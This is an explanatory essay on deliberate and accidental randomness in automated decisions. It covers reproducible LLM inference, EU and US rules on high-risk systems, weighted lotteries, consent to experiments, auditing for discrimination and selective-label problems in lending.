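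This still leaves the department one way to cheat. It could add invented applicants before making its commitments, then give any places they won to real people. Kroll and colleagues suggest preventing this with methods from secure electronic voting. They also stress that a system can follow its announced rules perfectly even when those rules are bad or unlawful. An operator has to build in these protections from the beginning, because a later audit cannot recover random numbers that were never saved.

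### Variation that nobody recorded

An evaluator needs to know how likely each choice was, and an auditor needs to know what determined a particular result. The accidental variation in AI models, which comes from rounding and how servers group requests, normally leaves no record of either.

Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested this with six text-to-image models. They kept the prompt and seed fixed, and compared an image generated alone with one generated in a batch with others. For one model, Emu3.5, none of 100 such pairs was identical, and the average similarity was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the new images were as good as the originals, but some were visibly worse, particularly those with digits or counters.

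When the researchers repeated a run with the same batch on the same hardware, every image was bit-for-bit identical. So the variation wasn't truly random, and an operator could in theory reproduce it by recording the contents of every batch. But to repeat one customer's request, the operator would have to keep other customers' requests and run them again. The record would still not show how often a different batch would have led to a different result, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

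A better solution is to stop the batch from affecting the result. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write the output of a language model as

output = F(prompt, seed; model, deployment, fixed settings; batch),

where the deployment includes the hardware and the serving software. A server is *batch-invariant* if changing the batch never changes the output. The operator can then repeat any reply from the other items, all of which are practical to record.

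### Making language models repeatable

The batch affects the output because computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

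A server changes the order of addition to keep all the cores of its chips busy. When there are too few requests for each core to handle a different one, the software divides one request's sums among several cores and adds the partial results at the end. Thinking Machines wrote software that keeps the order the same by using a fixed block size. However many cores are free, it divides 1,000 values, for example, into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. In an early test, this raised the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

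Repeating a reply also requires repeating the random choice of each token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for running language models, does this. The program uses each request's seed to calculate a random number for every possible token. It adds this number to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

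Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "credit" a probability of 0.4. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92. The program adds a random number to each and picks the option with the larger total. If the random numbers are 0.20 and 0.90, the totals are −0.31 and −0.02, so it picks "credit". The same prompt and seed will always give "credit", but over many seeds the program picks "refund" 60% of the time, because the random numbers are drawn from the Gumbel distribution. If a language model acts as the router and names the assistant with a single token, a server that samples this way can provide both the propensity (the probability of the choice it made) and a way to repeat the draw.

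Long replies are harder to repeat than single choices. In the help service, a rounding error that changed A's probability from 0.05 to 0.0501 would change the choice for only one hard request in 10,000. But if rounding changes one token in 10,000, about 5% of 500-token replies will contain a changed token, and all the text after it may differ.

SGLang's first deterministic mode was on average about 34% slower than normal, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. The slowdown could also affect other customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower operations. The paper's method generates text at normal speed, checks the tokens with a repeatable calculation and regenerates any that don't match, so only the requests that need exact repetition require the extra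 work.

Later systems have reduced the slowdown further. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast operations but controls the size and shape of the calculations that the server gives them. It handled 15% to 324% more traffic than batch-invariant methods. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast operations already give the same result for any batch, and that results vary because the server switches between operations as traffic changes. Their software, Detent, finds the few settings that control this switching and fixes them in advance. In tests on two large models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM.

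Detent's overhead stays low only if the operator chooses settings that suit the expected traffic, and its results stay identical only while those settings stay the same. The operator therefore has to record the settings and keep a copy of the old software. New hardware can also change the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses one such change, dividing a model among a different number of chips, by keeping the order of addition fixed.

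Outsiders can check a provider's work even without exact repetition. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the customer and the provider share the seed, and the customer compares the provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model. Because the seed fixes the random part of each choice, an honest provider's tokens should match except for occasional rounding differences. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from a version compressed to save money. It works only for models that the customer or an auditor can run. A provider that chooses the seed could also generate many replies and deliver the one it prefers, which would still pass the check.

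## Demands of auditors, equal treatment and consent

A help service that keeps its random seeds can show that an honest random draw sent a customer's refund dispute to A. The customer may still object to the draw itself, because someone else with the same problem got B and neither was asked to consent. An outside auditor who sends the service matched requests to check for bias will also get answers that vary for no visible reason. These problems matter more when the decision is about a loan or a job.

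### What the rules require

The main legal rules for high-stakes systems mostly require things such as a record, a reason or a steady level of performance. A requirement to give the same output for the same input would forbid random decisions, but most of these rules don't include one.

The strictest parts of the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use in hiring and lending. These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards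 for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

Article 15 of the amended AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to "perform consistently" in that respect. On an ordinary reading, this applies to the level of performance, not to single decisions, and Article 9 requires providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds". If the help service resolves 79% of hard requests every month, it performs consistently even though the same request could go to either assistant.

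Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months and give authorities access on a reasoned request. But the list of events to record doesn't include propensities or random seeds, so a log could comply with the Act and still be useless for off-policy evaluation. Six months is also too short to observe outcomes such as loan defaults, which can take years.

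American bank regulators have moved further from fixed requirements. Zhou and colleagues' May 2026 survey still lists the 2011 guidance on model risk among the strict mandates that banks face, but regulators had replaced it a month earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks won't face criticism merely for departing from it. It recommends documentation, challenge by independent experts, and *outcomes analysis* (comparing a model's outputs with what later happened), but it does not call for identical outputs.

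The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, but KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about both. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the regulators withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

Medical device regulation comes closest to demanding identical outputs. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result every time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. The agency was distinguishing these algorithms from ones that keep learning, and a definition in a discussion paper doesn't ban algorithms that fall outside it. A device that randomizes using a fixed policy and a recorded seed might even count as locked if the seed is one of its inputs.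 The manufacturer would still have to show that every treatment the device could pick for a patient was safe for that patient.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. The instability that Zhou and colleagues found in computer-generated reasons makes this harder, but lenders can solve the problem even if they can't use an exact method. Using 5,000 random combinations per run instead of 100 raised the average overlap between two lists of top reasons to 0.97 on the German data.

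A random refusal would be harder to explain, because it would not be based on the applicant's finances. A lender can avoid random refusals by approving everyone its usual rule would approve, plus a random few of the others. Anyone it refuses will then have failed the usual rule, and the lender can tell them why.

### Treating like cases alike

The objection from equality doesn't depend on any of these rules. If two people are the same in every way that matters, favoring one of them seems to need a reason, and a coin toss isn't one. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes this problem in trials that give money to poor households, where it is hard to justify paying only one of two equally poor households. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people who got nothing considered the division unfair, and the resentment reduced their well-being.

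One reply is that fixed rules treat people less equally than they seem to. A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 0.500 rejects an applicant at 0.499 and accepts one at 0.501, although such a small difference in score doesn't meaningfully distinguish them. The scores also depend partly on chance. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a model with the same data, procedure and software seed. Measures of the model's fairness still varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases one version would have met a US legal threshold for fairness and another would have failed it, so how applicants are treated can depend on which version the company happened to deploy.

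Cooper and colleagues conclude that courts and scholars should look at the whole range of outcomes a system could have produced, as well as the outcome in a particular case. They were writing about chance in training, but the same approach suits deliberate randomness. By this standard, the help service treats two customers with the same refund dispute alike if each has a 5% chance of getting A. Its random choices are also easier to judge than chance variation in training, because probability theory can describe a recorded draw. Cooper and colleagues distinguish this kind of randomness from variation that probability theory can't reliably describe, such as some effects of hardware.

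However, their paper also supports the other side, since it points out that the law treats unpredictable results as a fault to correct. Judges do disagree with one another, but officials can be questioned about their decisions and must answer for them. An equal chance doesn't explain the decision to the person who lost the draw. Chance already plays a hidden role in fixed systems, which is a good reason to be less impressed by them, but that doesn't justify adding more chance.

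### The case for weighted lotteries

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness is a reason to randomize. It starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, a reason why fairness requires that a person be given something. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. If the hospital always picks the patient with the better chance, the second patient's claim counts for nothing, though it is almost as strong. Broome's solution is a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better chances. The patient who loses doesn't get the kidney, but at least had a chance of getting it.

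In the simplest version, a person's chance in each draw is their claim divided by the sum of all remaining claims. If three patients have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances of getting a single kidney are 45%, 30% and 25%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%, the second would get the kidney one time in a hundred, and the first would then probably die with almost no benefit to the second. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places in a training program, the 125 with the strongest claims get places outright, the next 250 enter a lottery for the other 125 places, and the remaining 625 get nothing.

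They tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those chosen stayed unemployed that long. The partial lottery lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points, even though it allocated half of the places by chance. The loss is small because the models couldn't distinguish well between people near the cutoff.

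Jain and colleagues also tried using uncertainty to choose who entered the lottery. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People whom every version ranked in the top quarter got a place outright, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions ranked them there. With one type of model, 15% of the people entered a lottery for 32% of the places. The loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery of the same size around the cutoff.

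Their other argument is about repeated refusals. They cite a report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software. Suppose four employers each accept a quarter of applicants. If all four use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no offer. If each employer instead held an independent lottery with equal chances, that share would fall to 0.75⁴, or about 32%. It would not be sensible to hire entirely by lottery, but partial lotteries have some of the same effect. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, accepting a 2% loss in expected results reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%.

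These lotteries are designed for fairness, but they can also produce data for later evaluation if the operator records each person's overall chance of getting a place. When there are several draws, this chance isn't a simple fraction, but the operator can estimate it by simulating the lottery thousands of times and counting how often each person gets a place. A partial lottery gives people far below the cutoff no chance of a place, so it produces no data on how they would do with one. The fairness argument for lotteries also works best for goods that can't go to everyone with a claim. A lender can usually approve every applicant who is likely to repay, so when it refuses a good applicant, the reason is an error rather than another applicant's stronger claim.

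### Experiments without consent

Randomizing choices also makes the people affected part of an experiment, usually without their knowledge. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that when companies run A/B tests on social media, users don't give consent and rarely find out. These tests also lack the usual protections for people in research. The risk is normally small, because most tests compare versions of a message. For sensitive topics, the paper recommends a platform where researchers can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

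A common reply is that changing a rule for everyone doesn't involve consent either. *Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom experiments, gives the example of a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class. The students face the same risk of worse teaching as they would in a controlled experiment, and the teacher learns less.

People seem to judge a randomized test of two policies differently from a decision to give everyone one of them. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about someone in charge, such as a hospital director, who either introduced policy A or policy B for everyone, or ran a randomized test comparing them. People often approved of A and of B but disapproved of the test, even when there was no reason to prefer either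 policy.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) argued that this result could arise even if nobody minded experiments. Suppose 20% of the help service's customers object to A because it is cheap, and a different 20% object to B because it reads their account history. Then 80% approve of each assistant on its own, but a test of both includes something that 40% object to. The test should therefore be compared with whichever policy each person likes less. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues matched ratings from different people, using a correlation they had measured in a new sample. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policy.

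Two other scenarios still showed an aversion to experiments, but Dietvorst and colleagues thought this was because of how the scenarios were described. In one, a hospital director could use either posters or badges to remind doctors about preventing infections. Only the description of the test showed that both were available, which made the director seem to be withholding a measure that might save lives.

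Heck, Chabris and colleagues then ran five studies in which the same people rated all the options (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, 2020). They again found people who approved of both policies but objected to the test comparing them. This design answers the statistical criticism but not the criticism of the descriptions.

Mažar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, repeated one of the original studies and ran six modified versions. According to Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, the exact repetition fully reproduced the effect, while the modified versions gave mixed results. Those versions changed many things at once, such as asking about several hospitals instead of one doctor and using six measures instead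 of one, so it is unclear which change mattered. Experiment aversion therefore seems real in some situations, but nobody has yet shown which ones.

This research may also make exploration look more acceptable than it is. Participants judged two policies when neither was clearly better, but when the help service sends a hard request to A, the operator expects A to do worse than B. Consent matters more as that expected loss grows, and "we could have done this to everyone" is a weaker defense if the operator would never have wanted to do so.

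Asking for consent can make the data less useful. Suppose customers may opt out of random choices and 20% do, so their propensity for A is zero. If A would resolve 62% of hard requests from the others, its success rate for all customers could be from about 50% to 70%. If the service instead includes only customers who actively agree, and 10% do, the range is 6% to 96%. An opt-out is therefore a reasonable compromise for low-stakes choices, provided customers know about it. For choices with serious consequences, an operator may have to get explicit consent and accept that the results apply only to the people who gave it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires informed consent for most real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on sale, though this doesn't clearly extend to systems already in use.

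Running experiments in secret is a poor way to avoid objections. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes a warning from Meyer and colleagues that policymakers who expect objections may skip experiments or run them in secret. An operator that skips experiments learns nothing about the alternatives, and people who discover a secret experiment have another reason to object. Dietvorst and colleagues think the best-known scandals arose because the policies were objectionable in themselves. The dating site OkCupid, for example, told some users that they were a better match than they were. Choosing those users at random didn't make the lie worse, and disclosing the random choice wouldn't have excused it.

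### What an outside auditor sees

Auditors often test for discrimination by sending pairs of requests that are identical except for one detail, such as whether the name is a man's or a woman's. If the system follows a fixed rule and nothing else has changed, different results for a single pair prove that the detail matters, but if the system makes some choices at random, the difference may be due to chance.

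Suppose the help service sends hard requests to A with probability 0.05 if the customer has a man's name and 0.10 if the customer has a woman's. An auditor who sees only which assistant replied needs about 430 requests for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company could therefore hide quite a lot of deliberate discrimination in the random variation.

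An auditor who can see the propensities avoids this problem and needs only one pair, because 0.05 and 0.10 are visibly different. If the company won't reveal the propensities but lets the auditor use the same random draw for both requests in a pair, any pair with different results proves that the name matters. The results differ whenever the draw falls between 0.05 and 0.10, so 32 pairs give an 80% chance of finding at least one such pair. A random system can therefore be easier to audit than a fixed one, since a probability shows a slight preference that a yes-or-no decision would hide. But the company has to cooperate, and the auditor must be able to check that the company uses the propensities it shows.

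Undisclosed A/B tests are a greater obstacle. Many sites assign each account to a version once and keep it there, so that users don't see the page change at every visit. Suppose an auditor creates ten accounts for men and ten for women, and the site is secretly testing a new version on a random half of all accounts. About one time in nine, the numbers of men's and women's accounts in the new version will differ by at least four. If the new version shows fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs, the auditor may report discrimination that doesn't exist. Sending more requests from the same accounts won't help, because each account stays in the version it was assigned.

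Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and miss real discrimination. If a site tests a discriminatory version on 5% of accounts, an auditor with 20 accounts has a 36% chance of never seeing it. Even if one of the accounts gets that version, the company can dismiss the result as a temporary experiment. Operators could prevent both mistakes by publishing a list of current tests and telling auditors which version each of their accounts received. The article of the AI Act that will give authorities access to logs doesn't cover journalists or independent researchers, who would still have to infer the versions.

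### Refusals that hide their own errors

Auditors also have a reason to want randomness. A lender can find out whether people repay only by lending to them, and an employer can learn how well people work only by hiring them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a "label" is the outcome a model tries to predict. Jain and colleagues note the same limitation in their setting, where nobody can observe how useful a place would have been to someone who didn't get it.

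Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $4,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 20%. Its model predicts a rate of 30% for 1,000 applicants with short credit histories, and it refuses them all. If the true rate is 12%, the lender gives up about $400,000, and 880 people who would have repaid get no loan. Yet the model can look excellent in every test, because the test data include only people whose loans the lender approved. If the lender trains its next model on the same kind of data, the data will contain nothing to correct the mistake.

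Suppose the lender approves 100 of the 1,000 at random, and 12 default. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the default rate is probably between 6% and 18%, all below the break-even point. If the model had been right, the experiment would have cost the lender about $50,000.

Random approvals also let an auditor test whether a lender treats groups fairly. If 88 of 100 randomly approved applicants from one ethnic group repay, compared with 70 of 100 from another, the lender has probably been holding the first group to a stricter standard. Under a fixed rule, the auditor could compare refusal rates but not how many refusals were mistakes.

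*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) shows that when outcomes are available only for people who received a favorable decision, training a model to predict outcomes and then applying a cutoff can make decisions less fair and less useful to the decision-maker. The paper proposes learning a random decision policy directly, using inverse propensity weighting. One version approves everyone the current model favors and randomizes only among the rest. This one-directional scheme also makes refusals easier to explain.

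Such data would also help meet the official requirements. A bank can't carry out a full outcomes analysis of its credit model if it never learns what would have happened to the people it refused. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, providers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk of biased feedback loops. Random approvals are one way to do that, although the Act doesn't require them.

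A randomly approved loan can harm the borrower as well as help, because a default can damage their finances for years. The lender could limit the harm by starting with small loans, but people may repay a $500 loan more reliably than a $10,000 one, in which case the lender would learn less about its normal lending. In hiring, a randomly chosen candidate takes a place from someone else. An employer can reduce this harm by randomizing who gets an interview instead of who gets the job. It would then learn whether its software rejects people who interview well, but not whether they would have done the job well.

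### Where to stop

Operators should exclude from randomization any action they wouldn't openly take for everyone in the same situation. This rules out deception, treatments known to be harmful, and anything that would be illegal as a general policy. The rule follows fairly directly from Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people dislike an experiment about as much as they dislike its worst option. Operators also don't need data on actions they would never adopt.

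When a decision is important and the good is scarce, the operator can limit randomization to near-ties. Candidates should count as nearly tied only when their order is uncertain, as with medical equipoise, not merely when their scores are close. Retraining a model several times, as Jain and colleagues did, is a practical way to find such cases, but it can miss the most valuable ones. If a lender has never approved anyone with a short credit history, every retrained version of its model may make the same wrong prediction about these applicants.

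Another of Jain and colleagues' methods is better suited to this problem. It identifies people unlike those in the training data and holds an equal lottery among them for any places that the usual ranking would have given to members of that group. In their tests, it flagged about 20% of people but randomized only about 2% of the places, with slightly greater losses than a lottery near the cutoff. The method would still give few chances to a group that the model consistently ranks low, because the usual ranking determines the number of places in the lottery. The lender would have to reserve some approvals for that group.

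Randomization is also hard to defend when it disadvantages people and the organization learns little from it. An employer that hires 40 people a year and randomizes 5% of its choices gets two random hires, and it will learn almost nothing about its hiring policy from their performance. An organization also learns little if nobody records the propensities or plans to use them.

Some decisions should never be random, however much an evaluator could learn. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because defendants don't compete for a limited supply of acquittals. Each defendant is owed a judgment based on the evidence in their own case. The same reasoning applies to benefits that the law grants to everyone who meets certain conditions, since anyone who qualifies should receive the benefit rather than a chance of it.

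Even there, an agency can randomize which decisions it checks. For example, it could send a random 5% of refused benefit claims to a second official who doesn't know the first decision, and pay any claimant it had wrongly refused. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often the second official would disagree. Nobody's entitlement depends on a draw, although some unreviewed mistakes will go uncorrected. These checks can't show what would have happened under a different decision, such as whether a defendant jailed before trial would have returned to court if released.
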